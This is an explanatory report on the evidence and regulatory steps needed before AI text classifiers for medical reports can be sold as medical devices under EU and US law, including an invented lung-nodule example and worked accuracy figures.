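# Regulatory validation of AI text-classification software as a medical device: the evidence required before clinical use

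## Clinical text classifiers, device law and measures of accuracy

A clinical text classifier is software that reads medical text, such as a radiology report or a referral letter, and assigns it one or more labels from a fixed set. Hospitals use these classifiers to identify reports that call for another scan, rank referrals by urgency and assign billing codes. When a label informs a patient's care, the software may count as a medical device under European Union or United States law, as pacemakers and surgical gloves do. Its maker may then have to show that it is safe and performs as claimed before selling it. Regulatory validation is the work of gathering that evidence and satisfying the body that decides whether the software can be sold.

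### What a classifier reads and returns

The simplest classifiers copy into a table what a doctor has already written. *Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,923 reports of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. For each report, the models filled in 14 fields, such as whether a clot was present and whether the right side of the heart showed strain. The instructions defined every field and listed the permitted answers. The best models outperformed a set of hand-written rules and did at least as well as eight radiologists at the same task. Answers counted as right if they matched the text of the report, whatever the scan itself showed. If a radiologist overlooks a nodule, any classifier that reads only the report will miss it too.

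Other classifiers add a judgement. *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up* (Park, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes models that identify incidentalomas, abnormalities found on a scan done for some other reason. The model gave each of seven body regions one of three labels: no incidentaloma, a harmless one, or one that needs follow-up. In the paper's example, the report of a CT scan done after an injury mentions a 2 cm adrenal mass, a simple liver cyst and a tiny kidney cyst. The model labelled the mass as needing follow-up and both cysts as harmless. The printed passage does not recommend follow-up for the mass, so the label adds to what the text states.

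*Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) reviewed 65 studies published up to the third quarter of 2024. Clinical decision support was the most common use, with 29 studies, and clinical notes were the most common material, a category that included radiology reports, pathology reports and discharge summaries. Some studies used models to determine cancer stage from pathology reports or find drug reactions in discharge summaries. One had GPT-4 read the notes on two emergency patients and pick the more urgent case. Others classified social media posts about vaccines or the abstracts of research papers, where no patient was waiting for the result. The review covers published research, which is an imperfect guide to what hospitals use.

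### Two ways to build one

One way to build a classifier is to train a smaller model on labelled text. Developers often start with a BERT-family model, which has already learned the patterns of ordinary or medical prose by predicting hidden words. They then fine-tune it on reports that people have labelled, adjusting its internal weights until its labels agree with theirs.

The alternative is to give a general-purpose language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT, written instructions called a prompt. The prompt describes the task and lists the permitted labels, sometimes with a few worked examples. In *Classifying Unstructured Text in Electronic Health Records for Mental Health Prediction Models*, Cardamone, Olfson and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to classify 4,553 terms from health records. The model agreed well with two clinicians when it only had to separate mental from physical health, and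 less well when it had to choose among 42 categories of mental health term. Of the 65 studies that Sakai and Lam reviewed, 35 fine-tuned a model and 17 used prompts.

A trained model needs labelled examples, often thousands, but it is usually small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. A prompted model needs no training examples, though somebody must still label reports to test it on. Many of the strongest models run only on a vendor's servers, so the hospital has to send patient text outside its own systems to use them.

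Whether a trained model or a prompted general model is more accurate depends on the task. At University Hospital Essen, Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, trained a small model on several hundred thousand radiology reports to assign German billing codes. They compared models on the F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms and is 100% when there are none. On 500 real reports, the trained model scored 70% and the best prompted model 58%. When the team removed the reports and codes that depended on the hospital's own surcharge rules, prompted GPT-5 scored highest, at about 90%. The training data reflected those local rules but the reports did not, so a general model could not infer them from the text.

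The wording of the prompt mattered even more. GPT-5 scored 11% on the real reports with instructions alone and 58% when the prompt also included code definitions and two worked examples. A prompted classifier consists of both the model and its prompt, so a manufacturer that edits the prompt changes the product.

Park and colleagues had only 280 reports for training, and the prompted models scored higher than the trained ones, with a best F1 score of 79% against 70%. The comparison may favor the prompted models because they were given the whole report, while the trained models were given each lesion's description and at most 100 characters of the text around it. *Trends and Trajectories in the Rise of Large Language Models in Radiology*, a scoping review, favored trained models for classifying radiology text, but its evidence on general models comes largely from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are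 now several generations old. Developers can also fine-tune a general model. *Open LLM-based actionable incidental finding extraction from [18F]fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT radiology reports* describes one fine-tuned with 1,999 reports, whose F1 score dropped from 92% on the internal test set to 79% on an external one.

### Device law in outline

Device law starts from the maker's stated purpose for the product. In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, classes software as a medical device if the maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. The intended purpose is whatever the maker states on the label, in the instructions, in the clinical evaluation and in sales material. US law uses the term "intended use" in much the same way. Two products could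 run the same model on the same radiology reports and only one be a device, because one maker sells it to assign billing codes and the other to flag patients for follow-up. The full tests for device status are more detailed.

Riskier devices face closer scrutiny. The MDR has four risk classes, based on a device's intended purpose and inherent risks, according to a Council of the EU document on the law's reform. Devices in every class need evidence before they can be sold. In the EU, the main part of that evidence is the clinical evaluation, which the European Parliament and Council defined as a planned, continuing process of collecting and assessing clinical data on a device's safety, performance and benefit.

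In the EU, a medical device's manufacturer defines its intended purpose, determines its risk class and assembles the evidence. No single EU office licenses devices, but for those above the lowest class, the manufacturer must also satisfy a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The manufacturer can apply the CE marking, which declares that the product conforms to the law, only after completing these steps. National authorities monitor devices on the market and can act against those that endanger health. They also decide, case by case, whether a borderline product is a device, and the European Commission can make that decision for the whole Union.

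In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds most of these powers. Its staff review the maker's submission and decide whether the product may go on sale. The review route depends on the device's risk and on whether a similar device is already on the market, and most of the lowest-risk devices need no submission. The FDA also polices devices in use. Neither the EU's CE marking nor an FDA decision has legal force in the other market, so a maker who wants to sell in both the EU and the US has to satisfy both systems.

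The EU rules may soon change. The Commission proposed a reform of the MDR in December 2025, and the European Parliament's public health committee has kept most of the proposal and added its own changes, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a notice from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the Parliament will vote in December 2026.

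### An invented example: flagging lung nodules

A lung nodule is a small spot on the lung, often found by chance. Most chance findings on scans are harmless, but some are early disease, so doctors must decide which to follow up. The Fleischner Society, an international society for chest radiology, publishes criteria for following up nodules seen on CT, but practice still varies. *GPT-4o for Automated Determination of Follow-up Examinations Based on Radiology Reports* cites a large analysis that found a nearly sevenfold difference between radiologists in how likely they were to recommend follow-up, after adjustment for patient and examination. Recommendations are also easy to miss when they appear in the last line of a report.

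In January 2022, Assuta Medical Centers in Israel set up a text classifier to identify chest CT reports that mention suspicious incidental nodules. *Natural Language Processing-Assisted Incidental Pulmonary Nodule Evaluation Program* (Shenholz, Hod and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier, which uses keyword rules rather than a language model. It flags a report that contains both a phrase suggesting a suspicious nodule and a phrase recommending further work-up, and a thoracic oncologist then looks at the images. Of 100 lung cancer patients who came through the programme, 48% had stage I disease, compared with 27% of 100 who came by ordinary referral. The comparison was retrospective, and a programme that looks for incidental findings will tend to find cancers at an earlier stage. Follow-up was too short to tell whether patients lived longer.

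Suppose a product of the same kind uses a language model to read finished radiology reports and flag those describing a lung nodule that needs follow-up. A clinician reviews the flagged reports. A hospital group runs 10,000 reports a month through the model, and 2% of them, or 200, are true cases according to the reference standard, which is the set of labels that testers treat as correct. These labels usually come from expert readers or from what later happened to the patient. The model has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 97%. All of these figures are invented, and they give the following table for one month.

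| | Nodule needs follow-up | No such nodule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 184 | 294 | 478 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 9,506 | 9,522 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 184 of 200, or 92%. It misses the other 16. (The best single model that Park and colleagues tested missed 5 of 29 findings that needed follow-up, or 17%, though 29 cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely.) Specificity is the share of non-cases that the classifier leaves unflagged, here 9,506 of 9,800, or 97%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged reports that are true cases, here 184 of 478, or about 38%. Most flagged reports are therefore false alarms, even though sensitivity and specificity are both above 90%.

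The reason is that non-cases outnumber cases by 49 to 1, so a 3% error rate among them produces more flags than a 92% success rate among the cases. Writing *p* for the share of true cases:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

With *p* at 0.02, the positive predictive value is 0.0184 / (0.0184 + 0.0294), or about 0.38. The same classifier gives a different result if *p* changes. Park and colleagues deliberately stocked their set of 400 reports with likely cases, and 58 of them (14.5%) had a lung finding that needed follow-up. With that share of cases, the invented classifier would have a positive predictive value of about 84%. A maker who quoted that figure to a hospital where 2% of reports are cases would be promising more than double the value its clinicians would see.

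Developers can often reduce missed cases by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. The team at Assuta deliberately put sensitivity ahead of specificity because a doctor was going to check the images anyway. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely models differ in this balance. The study tested 46 models, all now well over a year old, on whether each of 29 conditions was present in 380 clinical notes. It reports recall (sensitivity) and precision (positive predictive value). GPT-4 had a recall of 61% and a precision of 83%, while Llama 3.1 70B had a recall of 79% and a precision of 65%. One very small model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, had a recall of 100% and a precision of 15%. It must have answered yes to practically everything, since 15% is also the share of "yes" labels in the reference standard.

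Summary scores can hide these differences. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is close to useless for a rare condition. The invented classifier labels 96.9% of reports correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, is 70% for GPT-4, 71% for Llama 3.1 70B and 54% for the invented classifier. It gives a missed nodule the same weight as a false alarm, although a miss may delay a cancer diagnosis by months and a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a clinician's time.

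## When a text classifier counts as a medical device

Under both EU and US law, whether a text classifier is a medical device depends first on the purpose its maker gives it, and its accuracy is irrelevant. In the EU, software that informs the care of individual patients is a device even if a doctor checks every label. US law exempts some of this software, but only if the doctor is able to check the labels. A maker may therefore need a notified body's approval to sell a product in the EU but no review to sell the same product in the US.

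### The EU's five questions

In the EU, a text classifier counts as a medical device if it meets the MDR's definition of one. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (MDCG 2019-11 Rev.1, 2025) explains how to apply that definition to software. The group is made up of member state representatives and chaired by the European Commission, but its guidance is not legally binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the regulation. The revision was published on 17 June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). The Commission's one-page chart, *Is your software a Medical Device?*, reduces the test to five questions.

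The first step in the chart is to determine whether the product is software, meaning a set of instructions that turns input data into output data. Every text classifier is, whether it uses keyword rules or a language model, and whether it runs in the cloud or on a hospital's own server. The next step is to check whether the software controls a physical device or serves as an accessory to one, either of which brings it under the regulation. Few text classifiers do either, so for most the next step is to consider what the software does with data.

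Software that only stores, archives, transmits or losslessly compresses data is not a medical device, and neither is software that performs a "simple search". The Medical Device Coordination Group defines a simple search as retrieving records by matching their metadata against search criteria, or retrieving information as a library catalogue does. The 2025 revision of its guidance adds that a search is not simple if it contributes to a medical purpose, and gives as one example software that searches using natural language processing (computer methods that handle human language). This makes it much harder to argue that a classifier that finds every report mentioning a nodule is only performing a simple search. The first edition (2019) had the same definition of simple search but did not include this addition.

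Under the added sentence, the test depends on the software's purpose, whatever technique it uses. The keyword rules at Assuta are far cruder than a language model, but they pick out patients for a cancer specialist to review, which is hard to describe as a simple search. The test is also slightly circular, because a maker now has to know whether the software serves a medical purpose to decide whether it performs a simple search. Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found clarifications in the revision but no substantive changes. That seems right on this point, because the first edition already included a warning that software which analyses medical information may be a device if a medical purpose governs the analysis.

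Under the chart's next criterion, the software must act for the benefit of individual patients. This excludes software that only aggregates population data. The group also excludes tools intended only for epidemiological studies or registers, and generic treatment pathways not directed at a particular person. The remaining software must have its own medical purpose, as defined in the MDR. A product like the billing-code classifier at Essen is excluded at this step, if not earlier, because the group lists invoicing as a non-medical purpose.

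The Medical Device Coordination Group states that the risk of harm, including harm from a malfunction, is not a criterion for deciding whether software is a medical device. A scheduling program that loses an urgent appointment could seriously harm someone without being a medical device. Risk matters after software has qualified as a device, when Rule 11 of the MDR sets its class.

Nor does it help a maker that a clinician makes the final decision. The group describes decision support software as tools that combine general medical knowledge and algorithms with a patient's own data to give recommendations on diagnosis, prognosis, monitoring or treatment. It treats them as medical devices, with no exception for tools that show their reasoning. (A classifier that works mainly from laboratory results may fall under a sister regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which has its own risk classes.)

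### Classifiers inside health record systems

A hospital may never buy a classifier as a separate product, because the supplier of its electronic health record system can add one as a feature. The group therefore considers each module separately. A record system that merely replaces paper files is not a device, but a module inside it is one if it has a medical purpose. The group's examples include a module that flags possible drug interactions for patients with kidney impairment, and a laboratory module that rates how critical each test is and automatically reorders the queue using patient data. The laboratory module is probably the guidance's closest example to software that ranks referral letters by urgency, which changes the order in which patients are seen but need not diagnose anyone.

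The manufacturer has to define the boundary between modules and tell users which parts carry the CE marking, but its assessment has to extend beyond that boundary. If a device module displays its results on the record system's screens, the manufacturer must include those screens when it evaluates usability and clinical performance, even though they are not part of the device. For example, a nodule classifier might label every report correctly and still not help patients because the record system leaves its flags in an inbox that nobody opens.

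Sideri (2025), in *Revised guidance on classification of Medical Device Software in the EU*, says the main areas of change include modules and the link to the European Health Data Space, the EU's new regime for sharing health records. A manufacturer that claims its device works with record systems under that regime must meet both the medical device rules and the Health Data Space rules.

### The US exemption for decision support

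US law starts with a broad definition and then takes things out of it. Software intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease is a device under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act amended that law to remove five categories of software function from the definition. One of them, in section 520(o)(1)(E), is clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient. A function qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

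1. **Inputs:** it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. **Medical information:** it displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. **Recommendations:** it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
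4. **Independent review:** it enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, then reissued it on 29 January to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of recommendations. Like the EU guidance, it is not binding. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can cancel the exemption for a particular function if the Secretary finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Doing so requires a comment period and then a final order.

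Text usually meets the conditions on inputs and medical information because a finding appears in a report only after a person has interpreted the image. The FDA lists radiology reports, discharge summaries and single laboratory results as examples of medical information. Software that reads a radiologist's measurement of a nodule may therefore be exempt, even though software that measures the same nodule on the scan is a device.

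Software that analyzes written data can still count as a medical device, because the FDA treats some written data as a pattern. Examples include a file of genetic variants and hourly pulse and oxygen readings drawn from a patient's electronic record. A classifier that looks for signs of deterioration in nursing notes full of such readings could therefore count as a device, although the FDA does not discuss that case.

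### What makes text software a device again

The condition on recommendations is hard for classifiers to meet because they output a single label. The FDA interprets it to mean that exempt software gives a health professional options to consider. The software may rank those options and list possible next steps after a hospital visit or a procedure. It may not give a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive, or be meant to replace the professional's judgement. The FDA counts nurses, pharmacists and technologists as health professionals, but software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is a device.

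Software for urgent, critical decisions generally fails the condition on independent review because the user is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of a recommendation. The FDA adds that people rely more heavily on automated suggestions under pressure, a tendency known as automation bias. It sets no cut-off in minutes or hours. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours remains a device. However, the transcript of an FDA town hall held on 11 March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), includes a softer view from Aneesh Deoras, an acting division director at the agency. He said that some recommendations about harm within 24 hours could still be exempt, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. He added that an alert can be exempt if the professional has time to consider the reasons for it.

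A calm, well-hedged recommendation can still fail if its basis is hidden. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling:

- state the purpose, the intended users and the patient population;
- identify the information the software needs;
- explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm, with what data and what results;
- show the facts about the individual patient that bear on the recommendation, including any that are missing.

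Developers may use another approach that achieves the same end. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, think the new version calls for less detail than the old one, partly because it warns against overloading the reader.

Even the developers of a language model cannot fully trace how it reached an answer. Deoras said at the town hall that such a model may still meet this condition if the software "can sufficiently enable" a professional to review the basis for the answer, which restates the existing standard. The FDA says developers may need usability testing to show that their design works, but Deoras offered no specific recommendations for such testing. The maker judges first, and can ask the FDA for a determination if in doubt.

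### Enforcement discretion for a single recommendation

Sometimes only one course of action makes clinical sense. Software that recommends only that course, rather than a list of options, still fails the condition on recommendations, so it is a device. Since January 2026, however, the FDA has said it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against such software if it meets the other three conditions, a policy called enforcement discretion.

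Several of the FDA's examples resemble text classification. In one, software uses the history and documented findings of patients with chronic low back pain to assign each patient a single care pathway from a fixed set, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon. A professional reviews the result and acts on it. Enforcement discretion does not apply if the back pain follows an injury and may need immediate treatment. In another example, software turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation drawn from clinical guidelines. The discretion does not apply if the software also analyses the image, or if its recommendation relies on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources.

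Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm briefing, points out that the FDA does not explain how a developer should decide that only one recommendation is "clinically appropriate". This is a problem for a classifier, which returns one label for every patient, including those about whom two competent doctors would disagree. Gonzalez and Newberger wonder why the FDA did not instead widen its reading of the statute, which would have had the same result for developers. Under the current policy, a company that relies on the FDA's enforcement discretion is still selling a device, and the agency can withdraw that discretion if it sees fit.

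### Reports that lead to different answers

The FDA's examples include several tools that analyze text written by radiologists. They differ in their output and in what they disclose to the clinician.

| What the software reads | What it returns | The FDA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and a radiologist's report of low bone density and tiny fractures | A list of follow-up options | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |
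| The medical record, including the latest mammography report | A list of follow-up options | Device: undisclosed basis |
| A radiologist's findings and admission data for a stroke patient | Whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre | Device: specific and time-critical |
| A radiologist's score or report on the head CT of a suspected stroke patient | Whether to start a specific drug | Device: specific and time-critical |

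The bone-density and mammography tools do nearly the same job. Both take a radiologist's report and return a list of options, which for low bone density might include a repeat bone scan or a referral. Neither is meant for urgent decisions. The mammography tool seems well documented at first. Its algorithm was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and its labelling describes its purpose, users, patients and outputs.

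The software fails because the clinician lacks the information needed to check its recommendations. The labelling does not make clear what the software takes from the record or the radiologist's report. It also gives no details on whether the developers kept their training and validation data separate, or on how the cases were spread across sites, ethnic groups and levels of breast density, so the clinician cannot tell whether the results would hold for other patients. Nor can the clinician see which variables drove a particular recommendation. A maker could fix the first two faults with better documentation. The third is harder to fix in a language model, which can readily list reasons that had little to do with its answer.

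Better documentation would not help with the stroke tools, because a clinician could have the full validation study to hand and still have no time to read it before deciding on a transfer. It makes no difference that a radiologist has already interpreted the scan and the software works only from the radiologist's words.

### Three versions of the invented classifier

Suppose the maker of the nodule classifier adapts its model into three products. The first, built for a registry, reads a year of chest CT reports and counts those that mention a nodule, by hospital and age group. In the EU, this software is not a medical device because, although it does more than a simple search, it does not act for the benefit of individual patients. In the US, it is not a device either, because it only counts reports and is not intended to diagnose or treat anyone. It therefore does not need to meet the four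 conditions for exemption.

That answer holds only while the software's purpose stays the same. If the maker added a button that lists patients whose nodules nobody has followed up, or promised in a brochure that the registry would catch missed cancers, the software would become a device in the EU and would need the exemption in the US.

The follow-up assistant is for clinicians. When a report describes a 9 mm solid nodule, the assistant displays the sentence describing it, the matching part of the Fleischner Society's criteria and a list of options, such as a repeat CT, a PET-CT scan or a biopsy. In the EU, the assistant is a medical device because it supports decisions about individual patients. Displaying the source sentence may improve the product but does not change its regulatory status.

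Under US rules, the assistant closely resembles the bone-density tool. It reads a report, gives a professional several options and leaves time to think, since doctors usually follow up nodules over weeks or months. It can be exempt, but showing the source sentence is not enough on its own. From that sentence and the criteria beside it, a clinician can see what the software read and why it offered these options, but not what data the model is based on or how often it misses a nodule. The mammography tool failed partly because it lacked such information. A careful maker would make the validation results available to clinicians, including the rates of missed nodules and false alarms.

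The original version of the invented product, which only flags a report as needing follow-up, is harder to categorize in the US. Its maker could present the flag as a reminder, or as the result of matching a report to a guideline, and the FDA accepts both as recommendations. Or the FDA might treat the flag as a single specific output, and the product would then depend on enforcement discretion, as the back-pain tool does. Either way, a flag with no reason attached would fail the condition on independent review. In the EU, the flag is a device under any of these descriptions.

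The third product is a medical device in the EU because it identifies radiology reports that describe bleeding in the brain and immediately alerts the doctor on call about the particular patient. Its maker might argue that it merely passes on what the radiologist wrote, and that communication is not a medical purpose. That argument would work for a system that forwards every report, but this one selects the reports that describe an emergency.

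The brain-bleed alert is also a device in the US. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional. Such software fails the condition on recommendations because it gives a specific output, and the condition on independent review because the decision is urgent. Enforcement discretion does not apply, since it covers only software that meets every condition except the one on recommendations. The alert therefore needs the FDA's attention and the follow-up assistant does not, even though the alert may be simpler to engineer and more accurate.

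### How much the 2026 guidance changed

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the January guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger largely accept that description. They say the FDA now reads the exemption more broadly and is more willing to leave devices alone, and that it made both changes without the public comment that normally comes before shifts this large. They agree that the FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software. But they ask whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety to some extent, since a risk score or likely diagnosis can do harm if nobody has properly validated it.

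Other readers see a smaller change. Covington concluded that the guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by another law firm, Cooley, calls the changes incremental. The American College of Radiology (ACR) says that the update reaffirms earlier interpretations for radiology, and that software analysing images to make diagnostic recommendations remains under FDA oversight.

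Much of this disagreement depends on the type of software. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who expects little effect on traditional radiology AI because it works on images. He sees a reversal for text, since the tool that drafts a report summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation would have needed FDA review under the 2022 version of the guidance. Lotter says the tool's new treatment "opens the door for many LLM use cases", but he also warns that the software could make a wrong recommendation and the professional might not catch it.

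For text classifiers, there is a stronger case for calling the change since 2022 deregulation. In 2022 the FDA regarded software as a device if it gave a single selected answer, or even said that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease, and a large share of clinical classifiers' work fits that description. Many such products can now go on sale without review if they are for non-urgent use and show the basis for their output. However, Congress has not changed the four conditions, and the FDA regulates urgent alerts as firmly as before.

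The guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one of the methods that a product's labelling might describe. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (models that produce text or images) and took comments until 19 October. It covers how to assess the risk of these devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports weighing how independently a device acts against how much damage a wrong output could do. It also asks the FDA not to apply the new framework to software that is not a device under the statute.

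## Risk class and the route to market

Once a text classifier counts as a medical device, its risk class determines how closely anyone outside the company examines the evidence before sale. EU and US class numbers do not match, so software in EU class IIb or even III may be in US class II.

### Rule 11, clause by clause

The MDR sorts devices into four classes, from I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to III (high risk). Many of its classification rules deal with physical hazards, such as energy or substances entering the body. Software more often causes harm indirectly, through wrong, incomplete or late information, and Rule 11 addresses that risk. The Medical Device Coordination Group divides the rule into three parts.

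**Information for decisions (11a).** Software falls in class IIa if it provides information used to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration. The group considers that this part applies to practically all medical device software, including software that estimates a person's risk of developing a disease. It also says the higher classes apply only when a decision based on wrong information is "reasonably likely" to have such an impact, a limit the rule does not state.

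Under 11b, software intended only to monitor physiological processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. Few text classifiers are intended only for monitoring. One that reads nursing notes for signs of deterioration also informs decisions, so 11a applies to it.

**Rule 11c** puts all other software in class I, but few products fall under it because 11a is so broad. The group's examples are an app that calculates a user's fertile days and one that turns selected symbols into speech for people who have difficulty talking.

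If several parts of the rule apply to one product, the strictest applies. A literal reading of 11a could put even a modest text classifier in class III, because a missed nodule may be an early cancer, and a patient who is not called back may die of it. In practice, manufacturers and notified bodies use a more graduated table in the group's guidance.

### The patient's condition and the weight of the information

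The table adapts a 2014 framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. Its rows show the patient's condition, and its columns show how much the software's output influences the clinical decision.

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
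| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The difference between driving and informing clinical management is hard to pin down. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the trade association for medical imaging and health IT, reproduces the forum's definitions. Software drives clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment, including through triage or by identifying early signs of disease. It informs clinical management if its output will not trigger any immediate or near-term action, such as when it lists options or gathers relevant facts in one place.

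The follow-up assistant for lung nodules fits the "informs" column because it shows a clinician the relevant sentence and a list of options. Its row is less obvious because most nodules are harmless. However, the product is meant to catch cancer, which the group calls a critical disease in a similar example, software that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a BRCA gene variant. That software is in class IIa, and the assistant probably is too.

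The original product, which only flags a report as needing follow-up, looks more like triage, which puts it in class IIb in the critical row. Its maker could argue that doctors follow up nodules over weeks or months, so a flag triggers nothing in the near term and the product only informs. A notified body might not accept this, because the flag is meant to prompt someone to order the next scan.

The brain-bleed alert is in class IIb at least. If its maker claims that it diagnoses bleeding, rather than that it finds reports in which a radiologist has described bleeding, the alert moves to the left-hand column and class III. The group assigns the same cell to software that diagnoses acute stroke from images for use in treatment decisions. A few words in the intended purpose can therefore raise the class of an unchanged model. The class also depends on the patients. A model that ranks referral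 letters would be in class IIa at a clinic for minor sports injuries and IIb at a cancer clinic.

The group's closest example to text classification is software that scores depression from data entered about a patient's symptoms, such as mood and anxiety. The group considers depression a serious condition and the score a diagnosis, so it places the software in class IIb. A language model that produced the same score from a psychiatrist's notes would presumably also be class IIb. The group places software in class IIa if a specialist uses its output to decide which cognitive therapy a patient needs, because the software then drives the patient's care without making the diagnosis.

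The table does not include accuracy, so a maker cannot get a lower class by building a more accurate classifier. The group says that the table omits class I and is only illustrative, so a notified body can apply the wording of Rule 11 directly and reach a stricter result.

### What the class means for notified body review

A manufacturer of a class I device must meet the same general safety and performance requirements as manufacturers of higher-class devices. It writes the technical documentation, carries out a clinical evaluation and signs a declaration of conformity, but nobody outside the company has to review this work before the product goes on sale.

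From class IIa upwards, a notified body audits the maker's quality management system, the procedures by which the company designs, tests and corrects its products. It also reads technical documentation, in an amount that depends on the class:

- **Class IIa:** the file of at least one representative device from each broad category that the maker sells.
- **Class IIb:** the file of at least one representative device from each generic group, a narrower unit.
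- **Class III:** the file of every device.

These sampling rules make little difference to a start-up with a single text classifier, because its only product is the representative device. The expensive step is moving from class I to class IIa. Class III devices also need a clinical investigation (a study of the device in people), with some exceptions, according to COCIR. The maker of the brain-bleed alert therefore has a strong reason to avoid the word "diagnose" in its brochures.

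### The US classes and three routes

US law sorts devices into three classes by the controls needed to make them reasonably safe and effective. General controls, such as registration, truthful labelling and the reporting of serious incidents, apply to all three classes and are enough for class I. Class II devices also need special controls, which the FDA writes for each type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval, usually because they sustain life or carry a high risk.

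The FDA has a regulation for each established type of device that defines the type and sets its class. A software maker looks for the type that its product fits, because the US has no equivalent of the EU's Rule 11 for working out the class. Most class I devices and some class II devices need no premarket submission.

Most class II devices that need a submission use the **510(k)** route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker names a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and argues that its product is substantially equivalent. The FDA checks whether the two have the same intended use and, if they do, compares their technology. A difference in technology is acceptable if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker cannot rely on one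 predicate for intended use and another for technology.

The result is a clearance, which establishes that the product is as good as one already on sale, known as the predicate. If the predicate was never shown to help patients, the clearance does not show that the new product helps them either.

To get premarket approval for a class III device, the maker must show with valid scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. The approval covers only that device, and a competitor cannot use the device as a predicate for a 510(k).

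**De Novo.** A new type of device with no predicate is in class III by default, however mild its risks. A De Novo request asks the FDA to move it to class I or II. The maker sets out the risks, proposes a control for each and supplies evidence that the controls work and that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. Since 2012 makers have been able to apply without first failing a 510(k). If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type. The maker can then sell the product, and later makers can use it as a predicate.

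### A text classifier with no predicate

Of the invented products, only the brain-bleed alert clearly needs a route to the US market. The follow-up assistant can be exempt, and the simple flag may fall under enforcement discretion. The nearest established device type to the alert is radiological computer-aided triage and notification software, which is in class II. The FDA created this type in February 2018 by granting a De Novo request for ContaCT, made by Viz.AI. ContaCT analyses CT scans for signs of a blocked large artery in the brain and notifies a specialist.

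The FDA limits its definition of the type to software that processes images, and the alert reads only text, though it appears to do much the same job. Its maker could argue that both products have the same intended use, telling a specialist quickly about a possible emergency, and differ only in technology. That argument would depend on whether reading text raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, which it seems to do. A report may say "no evidence of haemorrhage", or describe a bleed from two years ago that has since resolved, and a language model may misread either. Even thorough testing on scans would not show whether the model makes these mistakes.

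Many text classifiers will lack a suitable predicate, because software that analyses scans or signals is a poor comparison for software that reads what a doctor wrote. The maker can ask the FDA for its view before submitting anything. If no predicate fits, a De Novo request is the realistic route, since few makers would want to seek premarket approval for software that sorts reports.

### What special controls demand of later products

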